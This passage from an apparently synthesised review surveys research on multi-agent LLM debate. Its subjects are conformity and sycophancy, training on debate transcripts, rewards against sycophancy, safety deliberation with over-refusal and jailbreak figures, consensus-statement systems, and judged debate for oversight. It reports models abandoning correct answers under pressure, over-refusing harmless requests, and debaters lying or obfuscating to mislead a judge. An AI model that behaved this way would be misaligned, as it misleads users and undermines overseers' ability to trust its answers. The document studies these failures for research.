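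$$(1-a)\,r - a\,v$$

Qwen working alone answered 57.3% of the MMLU questions correctly. At that accuracy, a round of debate recovers 8.1 points and loses 7.4, a net gain of less than one point. Bertalanič and Fortuna argue that the vote lost the copies' individual gains here, but those gains were small.

They also report that copies adopted the group's most common answer up to 85.5% of the time, and call this modal sycophancy. The measure describes how strongly a group converges, whether the majority is right or wrong, so a group of good mathematicians might also score high.

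Ministral's results on arithmetic show that abandoning an answer is not always a sign of conformity. The copies lost 70% of their right answers, but they adopted the most common answer only 26.5% of the time and agreed with each other less than copies that revised alone. When Bertalanič and Fortuna replaced the other copies' solutions with solutions to unrelated problems, the vote's accuracy still dropped from 48.3% to 31.3%. Well over half of the accuracy lost when copies saw each other's solutions therefore came from having other text in the prompt, regardless of its content.

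### Conformity, wavering and persuasion

Never changing answers during debate would be worse in many cases. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, recorded 6,925 debates, each among three copies of the same model. In 253 of them, a correct majority became an incorrect one. Reverting to the opening majority every time would have prevented 251 of these losses but undone 804 corrections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate, but debate overturned 2.2% of Claude's correct majorities and 8.5% of Llama's.

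The reason a model changes its answer also matters. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer questions from MMLU-Pro. Where the copies disagreed, the researchers asked each one again in three separate ways, each time starting from its original answer. They asked it to reconsider alone, showed it only the other copies' answers, or showed it their answers and reasoning. This gave 5,200 cases. The table sorts the changes by the least information that produced them. The second and third rows include only changes to an answer that another copy had given.

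| What was enough to change the answer | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being asked again | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Seeing the others' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Seeing the others' reasoning | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

In 37% of all cases, the copy changed its answer even when alone, with nobody to conform to. Hao and colleagues use the term "strict conformity" only for the 960 cases in the second row, which are 29% of the cases where the copy kept its answer when alone.

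Even this count probably includes some random changes, since a copy that keeps its answer once may change it the next time. On another test, when GPT-4o received the same request three times, its answers differed in 22% of comparisons. Switching after seeing only the others' answers is also not always a mistake. If three equally capable copies agree on a different answer, that is some evidence for it, though weaker than it looks because the copies share their training. The experiment shows what information a copy had when it changed its answer, but not why it changed.

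The third row comes closest to persuasion, and it contains slightly more losses than corrections. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o a wrong answer from a single peer, using cases in which it had seemed easy to sway. GPT-4o adopted the answer 64% of the time when the peer gave no reasoning, 78% when the peer added text that resembled reasoning but solved nothing, and 87% when the peer added a plausible false argument. The corresponding rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash were 20%, 12% and 37%. The false argument swayed every model tested the most often, so a transcript in which a copy responds to reasons may still be a poor example to train on.

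Hao and colleagues told copies to think independently in the 20% of cases where a switch seemed most likely. Both harmful and helpful switches became rarer, and accuracy did not measurably improve, so this instruction is not a solution by itself.

Contested questions have no right answer for a model to abandon. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) compares how much models say they agree with each other with how often they change position. The models debated 50 survey questions, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. When told to seek common ground, they reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of their replies, depending on the group. When told to test each other's positions, they reported it in 10% to 19%. A separate model that read the replies mostly gave them the same ratings. Yet the models' final survey answers matched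 their first answers in 92% to 97% of comparisons.

These models had few chances to give in, since they strongly agreed with most messages even without instructions about tone. They did sometimes concede part of an argument. In the debate about university education, one model conceded that university is not a fundamental right but kept its answer to the question. Transcripts like these could teach a model to sound agreeable but not to change its position. A measure of sycophancy based only on final answers would miss this.

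### What training does with a copy that gives in

Suppose that in the debate about the car, the copy with the right answer, 300 miles, reads the two solutions that give 48. It writes that it will change its answer to 48 because the others agree. What a model learns from this depends on which text the developer trains it on and what comes before that text in the prompt.

If the developer trains the model to imitate the whole transcript, the prompt contains what the other copies wrote as well as the question. The model becomes more likely to write that it will change its answer when it reads that others disagree. It also learns from good corrections, but these can look like conformity. Of the 960 switches that Hao and colleagues call strict conformity, only 36% led to the right answer.

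Filtering by majority vote can make sycophancy worse, because it keeps the responses of copies that join the majority and removes those of copies that hold out. Prompting copies to add a new step of reasoning before they switch answers, with a method such as reflect-critique-refine, might keep some unexplained switches out of the transcripts.

If the developer keeps only the question and the final solution, the model learns the wrong answer, 48. The training text doesn't connect this arithmetic mistake with other people's opinions unless the solution mentions them. The generators of Subramaniam and colleagues avoid the risk of such mentions because they train only on opening answers.

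In this example, direct preference optimisation (DPO) penalises a copy that insists on 300. If the copy gives in, the vote is unanimous, so DPO skips the debate and does not train on the copy's change of answer.

What the model learns also depends on the prompt. Samanta and colleagues included the other copies' first solutions, so the model learns to prefer 48 when others have said 48 if the majority is wrong, and to accept a correction if the majority is right. On mathematics, the training seems to have helped more than it hurt, because the Llama 8B copies improved more during a debate than they had before training. On questions where the majority is usually wrong, the same training could have the opposite effect.

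These predictions follow from the training objectives. The studies of training on majority answers mostly measured accuracy and agreement, not how often a trained model gives up a correct answer under pressure.

### Training a model when to give in

A developer with an answer key can separate good changes of mind from bad ones. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, introduced a method called Persuasion-Balanced Training that does this. Two small models discuss a trivia question for up to four turns. At each turn after their opening answers, the program writes several alternative replies, some from a model told to accept what it hears and others from one told to resist. Each alternative continues into its own conversation, so the result is a tree. A reply $y$ gets the score

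$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y'} s(y')$$

where $\text{correct}(y)$ is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers the replies that directly follow it.

One example question is when Rolls-Royce acquired Bentley, and the correct answer is 1931. Suppose one model has answered 1931 and the other objects that it was 1998. If the first model keeps its answer and two later replies also give 1931, its reply scores 3. If it switches to 1998 and only one later reply returns to 1931, its reply scores 1. Training then favors the reply that kept 1931. If the model had started with 1998 and the other had argued for 1931, switching would usually score higher.

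The researchers trained models on these pairs, first by imitating the preferred replies and then with DPO. Examples of resisting were more common, so they discarded some to balance the two kinds. They also trained versions on only one kind each. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B. In the first test, an opponent argues for a false claim over several rounds. In the second, a user replies "I don't think so. Are you sure?" The last two columns come from a test in which half of the challenges are wrong and half are right.

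| Training | Adopted false claims | Accuracy before and after "Are you sure?" | Kept a right answer | Accepted a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% → 40.1% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accepting only | 85.8% | 65.2% → 55.7% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resisting only | 15.1% | 43.9% → 43.5% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2% → 73.4% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

The second row matters most for debate data. Its training examples showed models giving up wrong answers for better ones, yet the trained model became much easier to persuade of falsehoods. Selecting transcripts that end in better answers is therefore not enough, because the model also needs examples in which a debater rightly keeps its answer. A majority filter removes these examples whenever the majority is wrong.

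Training only on resistance made the model hard to correct, and in some runs it ended up refusing to answer questions, which is why its accuracy was low even before the user objected. This version's accuracy also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 28 points. Training the two smaller models only on acceptance had little effect on their balanced test results, perhaps because these models already gave in to most challenges.

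Accepting-only training reduced the damage from "Are you sure?" but increased the adoption of false claims. This may be because "Are you sure?" offers no other answer to accept. A single test of pushback can therefore miss a change in sycophancy or even indicate the opposite change.

Balanced training also helped in debates. When an untrained 70B model debated a weaker 8B model, the result depended on which model answered first, because the weaker model could lower the stronger one's accuracy. Training the 70B model this way removed most of this effect and raised average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%.

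Stengel-Eskin and colleagues examined what made a balanced model switch answers. They could predict 96% of its decisions using only the probabilities it gave to its current answer and the proposed one. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. The model had learned to favor the answer it gave the higher probability, which works when those probabilities are a good guide to what is correct. This would not protect a model from a misconception it shares with its peers. On a contested question, it might lead the model back to whichever opinion its earlier training made most likely.

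### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Without an answer key, a developer can still avoid rewarding agreement for its own sake. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule from survey research. A model reads a true-or-false question along with a user's opinion and writes 64 independent responses. Each response contains an answer and a prediction of how many people would answer "true". The researchers use this as a stand-in for a prediction of the other responses. A response that chose answer $k$ gets the reward

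$$\log\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} - \sum_j \bar{x}_j \log\frac{\bar{x}_j}{y_j}$$

Here $\bar{x}_j$ is the share of responses that gave answer $j$, $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of the group's predictions for answer $k$, and $y_j$ is the response's own prediction for answer $j$. The first term rewards an answer that is more common than the group predicted. The second subtracts a penalty for an inaccurate prediction. GRPO then trains the model with this reward.

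Suppose a user makes a false claim, 60% of the responses agree with it and 40% reject it, and every response includes a prediction that 75% will agree. The first term is $\log(0.60/0.75) = -0.22$ for agreeing and $\log(0.40/0.25) = +0.47$ for rejecting the claim. This term therefore favours the minority, whereas a majority-vote reward would favour the user's mistake. But if every response had predicted that only half would agree, agreement would be more common than predicted, and the term would favour it instead. Because the method depends on the predictions, Mytsyk and colleagues expected sycophancy to rise early in training, while the predictions were still poor. It did in four of their five runs with this kind of reward.

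The method eventually worked well on SmolLM3-3B, a small open model. Adding the user's opinion changed the model's answer to 23% of the test questions before training and 4% after. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. Accuracy without it fell by two points, which could be due to chance on a test of 100 questions. A simpler method trains the model to imitate correct answers alongside varied user opinions, so it requires knowing those answers. It did slightly better, reducing the share of changed answers to 1% with about one eightieth of the computing power.

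Several other versions made things worse. When trained without the penalty for bad predictions, the model collapsed onto one answer. In the standard test format, the share of answers that changed rose 24 points, and accuracy under pressure fell 29. Another scoring rule, Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards a response for matching a peer, raised the share of changed answers by 11 points and lowered accuracy under pressure by 13.

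The original reward also did not help three of the four other small models in the standard format. The share of changed answers rose by 0.7 points for Llama, 2 for Qwen and 3 for Gemma, but these increases were too small to distinguish from chance. Phi-3 improved by 9 points, although the researchers had to use correct answers to choose a version saved before the model collapsed.

Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that a reward reduces sycophancy if it is larger for rarer answers. They rightly present this as a conjecture, because they ran each version only once. Their theory also does not explain why rewarding the predictions alone cut the share of changed answers by 14 points, compared with 19 for the full reward. The failure of a reward for matching peers is still a reason for caution about majority-vote training. When the prompt contains a user's opinion, copies of the model may agree because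 they are all deferring to that user.

### Does debate training make models sycophantic towards users?

None of these experiments trains a model on consensus labels or unfiltered debate transcripts and compares its sycophancy towards users before and after. Mytsyk and colleagues know of no work that uses majority-vote rewards to reduce sycophancy. Persuasion-Balanced Training comes closest, since it trains on debates and tests the model with a user who objects, but it uses an answer key to select replies.

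Sycophancy learned from debate transcripts could plausibly carry over to conversations with users. A debate program usually puts the other copies' answers where a user's message would go, so a model trained on debates practises responding to disagreement from that position. Accepting-only training made Llama 70B easier to mislead on questions from other datasets, which shows that habits learned in debates between models can spread. But a model may learn to treat text labelled as coming from other agents differently from a user's remarks. Training on final solutions alone may have no effect on sycophancy.

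An experiment could settle much of this with one model and one set of debates. The researchers would train separate versions on:

- solutions chosen by a vote before any copy had read another's answer
- final solutions chosen by a vote after the debate, without the transcript
- whole transcripts
- pairs of majority and minority solutions, with the other copies' answers in the prompt

All versions should be trained on the same questions and about the same amount of text. The first version is the baseline because it learned from a majority but not from a debate. If only the versions that saw other copies' answers become more sycophantic, the exchange is the likely cause. The debates should also include enough wrong majorities to compare versions trained with and without them.

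Each version would then respond to users who object with a wrong answer, object with a right answer, or only ask whether it is sure. Repeating the test with the same objections labelled as coming from another model would show whether sycophancy towards users and sycophancy towards other models change together. An increase in accepted corrections would mean the model had become more agreeable in general if it also gave up more right answers, and otherwise that it had become more responsive to valid objections. Detecting an increase from 20% to 25% in abandoned answers takes roughly 1,100 questions per version by the usual formula for independent samples, far more than the 100 that Mytsyk and colleagues used. Each version would also need to be trained several times, given how much the runs of Stengel-Eskin and colleagues differed.

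For contested questions, the researchers could use the test in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás et al., 2026). A simulated user discusses a topic such as euthanasia with the model for five turns. The user is for, against or undecided in separate conversations, and a judge model classifies the final reply. A model counts as sycophantic if it agrees with users on both sides. Across 13 existing assistants, the median sycophancy rate was 50% when users asked for the model's opinion and 79% when they argued their case without asking. Debate transcripts consist mostly of such arguments, so an effect of training on them would be most likely to appear in the second kind of conversation.

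## Training on deliberation about values and safety rules

Developers can use an answer key to decide which changes of mind to reward in a debate about facts, but no key exists for who should get a hospital's last ventilator. Anantaprayoon and colleagues therefore reward models for reaching an agreement. For *Learning to Negotiate*, they had Gemini 3 Pro write 1,100 dilemmas, from hospital triage to a coworker who takes credit for shared ideas, and 25 pairs of opposed personas. In one pair, the first persona always wants the cheapest option and the second wants to invest heavily in premium resources.

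### Rewarding a settlement

Two copies of Qwen3-14B play the personas. Each is told to pursue its own persona's aim, take account of the other's, and look for a solution that increases "Collective Agency", the researchers' term for growth in knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Once GPT-4o-mini judges that they have agreed, one copy writes up the plan, and GPT-4o-mini scores the write-up for Collective Agency from 0 to 5. If they fail to agree, the score is zero. The model is trained only on the dialogue, because the aim is to teach negotiation rather than summarising.

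During training, the agreement rate on held-out dilemmas rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds needed fell from 2.3 to 1.9. GPT-5.2 judged the quality of the settlements by comparing pairs of final answers to 100 new dilemmas. It judged each pair in both orders, and a win counted only if it picked the same answer both times. The comparison included a single-agent model trained for Collective Agency on open-ended questions without negotiation. In the table, "greedy" means a model always chose its most probable next token, and "sampled" means it chose with some randomness.

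| Comparison | First model's win rate, greedy | First model's win rate, sampled | Rounds needed, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation-trained against base | 57.1% | 63.0% | 1.60 against 2.13 |
| Single-agent against base | 39.8% | 41.8% | 1.73 against 2.13 |
| Negotiation-trained against single-agent | 67.7% | 72.8% | 1.60 against 1.73 |

The 57.1% could be due to chance, since its standard deviation over three runs was almost ten points. The result with sampling is more reliable. Training also raised the lowest score in each group of dialogues from about 1.6 to 3.9. The best dialogues had little room to improve, so the model mostly learned to avoid bad negotiations.

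The single-agent model lost to the base model even though it had been trained for the same values. Anantaprayoon and colleagues found that its proposals were often consistent with those values but impractical. It also reached agreement in fewer rounds than the base model, so needing fewer rounds is poor evidence of better negotiation. The researchers acknowledge that quick agreement may be premature compromise.

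### What the reward leaves out

The reward strongly favors early compromise. Suppose the copies hold eight dialogues about the ventilator. Six end in settlements that score 4, one ends in a poor settlement that scores 2, and one ends without agreement. Under GRPO, each good settlement gets an advantage of +0.54, the poor one gets −0.90, and the failed dialogue gets −2.33. Training therefore penalizes a failure to agree more than twice as heavily as a poor settlement, even if the copy that refused to settle had a good objection.

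The reward also doesn't depend on whether either persona got what it wanted. It scores the plan against Collective Agency, so a copy can abandon its persona's aim and still be rewarded if the plan scores well. Some of the conflicts were also shallow because training drew the persona pairs at random. A dilemma about a ventilator could go to one persona that wants a beautiful solution and another that cares only about function.

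All the judges were models, and in one printed example the judge applied a criticism unevenly. The example concerns a therapist whose client confesses to a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. The base model and both trained models recommended helping the client to come forward, and differed mainly on whether the client should do so anonymously. GPT-5.2 preferred the negotiation-trained model's answer and criticised the base model for overpromising that the innocent person would go free. But the preferred answer contained a similar promise, that its approach "ensures the innocent person is exonerated". Both plans depend on the client agreeing to come forward, and the therapist's dilemma is hardest if the client refuses.

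The negotiation-trained model learned from dilemmas with opposed personas, while the single-agent model learned from other questions, so the experiment does not show that negotiation caused the improvement. Anantaprayoon and colleagues did not test the dilemmas, personas, dialogue and training method separately. A useful control would be to give one copy the same dilemmas and both personas, and train it to write a solution without discussion.

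### Safety reasoning written by several models

Models deliberating about safety have more definite guidance, because a developer has usually written down the rules. A model can fail by giving a harmful answer or by over-refusing, which means refusing a harmless request such as how to "kill" a Python program. A model that refused everything would never give a harmful answer, so a safety method needs to be tested for both failures.

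Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, had copies of Mixtral 8x22B deliberate over five safety policies, including one against hateful or threatening content and one that requires helpfulness. The process has four steps:

1. One copy lists the possible intentions behind a user's request, harmless and harmful.
2. A copy writes a first chain of reasoning and a first answer.
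3. Two copies take turns correcting or extending the reasoning, until one agrees with the other or they reach a limit on rounds.
4. Another copy, the refiner, removes reasoning that is repetitive, deceptive or against the policies.

The resulting training text is a single chain of reasoning followed by an answer. It contains the conclusions of the deliberation but not who disagreed with whom, so it is closer to a consensus statement than to a debate transcript.

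The researchers fine-tuned two models on 5,000 safety examples and 5,000 general ones. Mistral 7B had little previous safety training and Qwen2.5 7B had a lot. For comparison, they also trained both models on existing answers to the same kinds of request, without reasoning.

| Model and test | Before | Trained on existing answers | Trained on deliberated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, harmful answers to real users' requests | 69.0% | 66.5% | 14.1% |
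| Mistral, harmful answers to jailbreaks | 48.9% | 33.0% | 6.0% |
| Mistral, over-refusal | 1.2% | 12.4% | 8.2% |
| Qwen, harmful answers to real users' requests | 4.5% | 40.6% | 3.5% |
| Qwen, harmful answers to jailbreaks | 27.2% | 40.5% | 4.6% |
| Qwen, over-refusal | 0.8% | 2.0% | 6.4% |

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Training on deliberated reasoning made both models much more resistant to jailbreaks, but they refused more harmless requests. Qwen's accuracy on five MMLU subjects, which test general knowledge, also fell from 75.8% to 60.5%.

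It is less clear how much of this came from deliberation. When Kumarage and colleagues trained models on reasoning that a single copy had written about the same policies, the models gave about as few harmful answers but refused more harmless requests. Most of the safety gain therefore came from reasoning about the rules, and the multi-agent process mainly reduced over-refusal. The refiner may explain that reduction. It is meant to remove repetitive thoughts, among other things, which the researchers believe cause over-refusal, and the single copy's reasoning did not go through the deliberation process that ends with the refiner.

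The method also ran into a familiar problem with DPO, which learns from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers. The fine-tuned Mistral model followed the policies so consistently that even its worst answers made poor rejected examples. To create the contrast, the researchers had another model write misleading text expressing bad beliefs, placed it before the Mistral model's answer, and used the flawed reasoning that followed as the rejected examples.

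### Lessons from debates that go wrong

A debate about a harmful request can also make a model less safe. In *RedDebate*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025) had three small models discuss such requests for three rounds. Llama and Phi often began with a short, cautious answer and then gave a harmful one as the other models questioned them. A developer who trained a model on the full transcripts would also be training it on the harmful answers.

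Asad and colleagues instead turn each harmful answer into a lesson. A safety classifier checks every answer in the debate, and when it finds a harmful one, another model writes an explanation of what went wrong. Two of the method's four versions put the lessons into the models' prompts or into a program that blocks similar requests, without any training. The other two fine-tune the debaters on all the lessons collected so far whenever ten new ones have accumulated, and one of these also puts lessons in the prompts.

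On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, 38.7% of the models' answers were harmful when each model answered once on its own. This fell to 21.0% in debates in which an extra model, GPT-4o-mini, asked probing questions. Fine-tuning on the lessons reduced it to 14.1%, and also including them in the prompt reduced it to 6.1%. With fine-tuning, the rate fell from 15.8% to 4.6% for Llama but stayed at 21.6% for Phi. The fine-tuned models were still debating when tested, so these results do not show how safe a trained model would be on its own.

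Fine-tuning alone did not increase over-refusal. Llama answered 91.6% of a set of harmless but suspicious-looking questions, up from 82.4%, and the other two models hardly changed. Fine-tuning combined with prompts, however, reduced the share of these questions answered from 73.6% to 59.6% for Mistral and from 80.8% to 72.8% for Phi.

Agreement was a poor reason to end these debates. When the researchers stopped each debate as soon as all three answers in a round were safe, they saved 46% of the computation but lost lessons from failures that would have appeared later. The rate of harmful answers rose from 16.0% to 17.8% in a version that put the lessons in the prompt.

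### A critic that has to improve the answer

Anantaprayoon and colleagues' negotiators earn nothing unless they agree. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, disagreement pays if it leads to a better answer. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B answers the user, and a second copy decides whether the answer is harmful, a needless refusal or satisfactory. If it finds a problem, it writes a comment and the first copy revises the answer. The first copy's reward is 1 for an answer that is neither harmful nor a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. The critic's main reward is

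$$R(\text{revised answer}) - R(\text{original answer})$$

where $R$ is the first copy's reward. The critic therefore gains when its comment turns a bad answer into a good one, and only if it also correctly identified what was wrong. Both copies train together, and users' requests go to the pair.

The table averages harmful answers over three sets of adversarial prompts and needless refusals over two sets of harmless ones.

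| System | Harmful answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| One model, untrained | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| One model with a safety filter | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| One model after reinforcement learning | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Two copies, untrained | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| Two copies, trained together | 3.7% | 7.6% |

Reinforcement learning with the same reward lowered refusals to 8.6% in a model working alone, so most of the improvement in refusals did not require a second model. Adding the critic mainly reduced harmful answers, from 12.2% to 3.7%. The same pattern held on FORTRESS, a benchmark whose prompts were not in the training data. The single trained model gave harmful answers to 22.8% of the adversarial prompts and the pair to 6.2%, with nearly equal rates of needless refusal.

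In another test, the researchers replaced the critic's feedback with a standard sentence based on the correct label, such as an instruction to avoid refusing. The sentence gave no reasons. This lowered harmful answers to 7.0% but left needless refusals at 16.6%. A model that has refused a request as dangerous apparently needs an explanation of why answering is safe. Training also made the critic comment less often on ordinary requests, from 42.6% of them to 6.7%.

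In all three safety studies, a model classified answers as harmful or not, but people can compare its classifications with a written rule. Asad and colleagues did a check of this kind on 315 answers, and their classifier agreed with human labels 87% of the time. No comparable check would show that a settlement about the ventilator is correct. The closest substitute is to ask the people who disagree whether they accept it.

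### Statements that people endorse

Bakker and colleagues built their 2022 system on such judgments. Groups of four or five people in Britain wrote opinions on political questions, then rated draft consensus statements for quality and for how much they agreed with them. The researchers fine-tuned the drafting model on statements with an average quality rating of at least 6 out of 7, whatever position the statements took, so that the drafts would keep a range of stances. They used the agreement ratings to train a second model to predict how much each person would agree with a draft.

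A formula then combines the predictions $u_1, \dots, u_n$ for the members of a group:

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the formula gives the average. As $\alpha$ grows, the least satisfied member counts for more, until only that member matters. Suppose three people would rate one statement 7, 7 and 2, and another 5, 5 and 5. At $\alpha = 0$ the first statement scores higher, 5.3 to 5. At $\alpha = 1$, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, the second scores higher, 5 to 4.6. In practice, the choice of $\alpha$ made no reliable difference to people's average or lowest agreement ratings.

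More than 70% of the time, participants preferred the system's statements to those of a model that had only been prompted, and more than 65% of the time they preferred them to the best opinion written by a member of the group. The researchers sometimes secretly left one or two people's opinions out of the drafting, and those people were more likely to dissent from the result. If the statements had been platitudes that anyone would accept, leaving someone out should have made little difference.

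In 2024, Google DeepMind introduced a successor, the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a political theorist who stressed the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. The drafting model writes a set of candidate statements, for example 32, and a second model predicts how each participant would rank them. A ranked-choice voting rule picks the winner. Participants then write critiques, which the system uses to draft a revised set of statements. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain that ratings assume one person's strength of feeling can be weighed against another's, which rewards people who exaggerate. Rankings avoid this but are not necessarily fairer to minorities, because in the example of the two statements, two people out of three would rank the first one higher.

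*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. This is a modest majority, although the machine took seconds rather than the minutes the mediators needed. The simulated election contributed more to the statements' popularity than the drafting did. The small model that predicted rankings also did better than a much larger general-purpose model, because it had trained on people's preferences for this task. This gives reason to doubt that GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training, could tell which settlements in *Learning to Negotiate* real opponents would accept.

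### Drafting for a group or holding an opinion

Bakker and colleagues stress that they did not train their model to hold a particular opinion. Their drafting model learns to predict a statement from a question and a group's opinions, so a different group gets a different statement. If a developer fine-tuned an assistant on the same questions and winning statements without the opinions, the assistant would learn to say that current speed limits are appropriate whoever was asking, and would present a compromise between three people as its own view.

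A system can weigh opinions unfairly even when they are all present. The Habermas Machine's first statements gave majority and minority opinions about as much weight as their numbers warranted. After the critiques, the revised statements gave the minority more than its share. One likely reason is that people who disliked the first statement had more to criticise. The extra weight may help a group reach a statement that nobody rejects, but it would mislead a developer who took the statement as a measure of majority opinion.

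A more basic objection is that deliberation need not aim at consensus. Zaghouani attributes this argument to Volpe, who wrote in 2025 that Habermas himself did not want to organise deliberation around consensus. On this view, people deliberate to exchange reasons and govern themselves, and a system that searches for the most acceptable text may cut that process short. Other critics add that the choice of what to optimise already favours one view of deliberation's purpose.

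Tessler and colleagues defend the machine as a mediator with a limited job, which is to draft statements for participants to approve while the discussion happens elsewhere. Organisers can change the voting rule to give minorities more weight. They also say that the goals of deliberation vary, since resolving a conflict may depend on trust while a political negotiation may need an agreed document. This defence is a good answer to the worry that the system ignores some participants, but a weaker one to Volpe, because the system still produces one statement when the voting rule changes. Tessler and colleagues also warn that maximising endorsement in large groups could lead to short, bland statements.

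Zaghouani proposes a format that would preserve more of the disagreement. Each statement would represent at least one minority critique and include a line naming the remaining conflicts, and participants could challenge any clause that misrepresents them. In the speed-limit example, that line could record that two of the three people wanted some limit lowered. The proposal is untested, but it would suit training data well because a model can learn to report a disagreement only if the text mentions it.

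### How the order of speaking changes a moral verdict

The rules of a discussion can affect its outcome as much as the participants' opinions do. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing the posts on which commenters disagreed most. The models debated each dilemma for up to four rounds to decide who was at fault. The researchers trained no models, but a developer might use debates like these as training text.

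In one format, the models answered at the same time and then read each other's verdicts. GPT changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of its debates with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28% to 41% of debates. GPT and Gemini began with different verdicts but later agreed on 290 dilemmas. At least 284 of those agreements were on GPT's original verdict, because GPT changed its verdict in only six debates. GPT was also the most lenient model, initially clearing the original poster in about 80% of cases, compared with just over half for the other two. A model trained on these consensus verdicts would mostly learn GPT's leniency.

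In the other format, the models spoke in turn, and GPT became the most compliant. It agreed immediately in nearly 90% of cases when Claude spoke first, while Claude agreed immediately in only about 40% when GPT spoke first. The two had agreed on 66% of dilemmas when answering independently, so Claude disagreed more often after reading GPT's verdict.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to all the debates to separate the habit of following other models from the habit of repeating one's own verdict. Each model that had already given a verdict in the same round multiplied GPT's odds of giving it by 9.2. If GPT would otherwise have chosen a verdict 20% of the time, hearing it from one other model would raise this to about 70%. From the same starting point, Gemini would rise to 57% and Claude would barely change. GPT was also the most likely to repeat its own previous verdict. Calling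 a model stubborn or compliant is therefore misleading unless one also explains how the debate worked.

When all three models spoke in turn, they reached consensus on nearly every dilemma, but the verdict they agreed on depended on the speaking order. When GPT went first and Claude last, the group cleared the author in over 70% of cases, and this effect disappeared when Claude went second. A developer could therefore get different moral labels from the same models and dilemmas by changing the speaking order. Collecting independent verdicts first and then varying the order would at least show which labels depend on it.

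The researchers also had another model label each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48. GPT more often cited personal autonomy and honest communication, while Claude and Gemini more often cited empathy and constructive dialogue. When models started with different verdicts and later agreed, the overlap between the values they cited rose by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% when they never agreed. After changing their verdicts, Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT's arguments about personal liberty.

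This could mean that the values persuaded them, or that they adopted the verdict first and then borrowed the reasons that went with it. The value labels are also rough, because the classifier's labels overlapped with a human judge's only about as much as those of two debaters who agreed overlapped with each other. When instructed to emphasise empathy, all three models cited it 20% to 40% more, but the pattern of changed verdicts and agreements stayed largely the same, which is another reason for caution about treating values as causes. Training on such debates could teach a model to talk about empathy without changing whom it blames.

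## Training debaters on a judge's verdict

In a judged debate, two copies of a model argue opposite sides, a weaker model decides which argued better, and training makes the model more likely to produce the winning text. A copy that gives in loses, whereas *Learning to Negotiate* rewards the two copies for agreeing.

A judged debate could catch errors that a vote misses, such as the majority's wrong answer of 48 miles in the car problem. One copy might submit 48, and another would earn its reward by convincing the judge that 48 is wrong. It could point out that, at the solution's own figure of 25 miles per gallon, 12 gallons give 300 miles. A judge that couldn't have solved the problem may still be able to check that multiplication. The number of copies that made the mistake would no longer matter, but an error shared by the solver, critic and judge would still get through.

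### The assumption about honest argument

Irving and colleagues based their 2018 proposal on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. But a debater must be able to find the flaw in a lie and explain it in terms the judge can follow. Both sides must also try to win, because two cooperating debaters could mislead the judge.

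*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) discusses obfuscated arguments, which are false but so tangled that an opponent cannot show where they go wrong. If such arguments are common, a judge cannot treat an unrefuted argument as proven. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) also notes that in some debates a compelling lie can defeat the correct answer.

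Training may not produce honest debaters even where honesty is the best strategy. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents on a variant of debate that in theory favours honest play, but the agents settled on uninformative strategies.

The important quantity for training is how much more reward a debater gets for arguing for the truth than for lying. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) measures this directly. If a judge believes a truthful debater with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the advantage of honesty is $\log 0.8 - \log 0.6 \approx 0.29$. In a small test on 100 arithmetic problems, debate gave honesty a larger advantage than any arrangement in which the judge heard only one side.

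### Two earlier experiments

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to argue about short stories. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one, and each debater had to defend the one it was assigned. The debaters could read the story, but the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the parts of it that they quoted.

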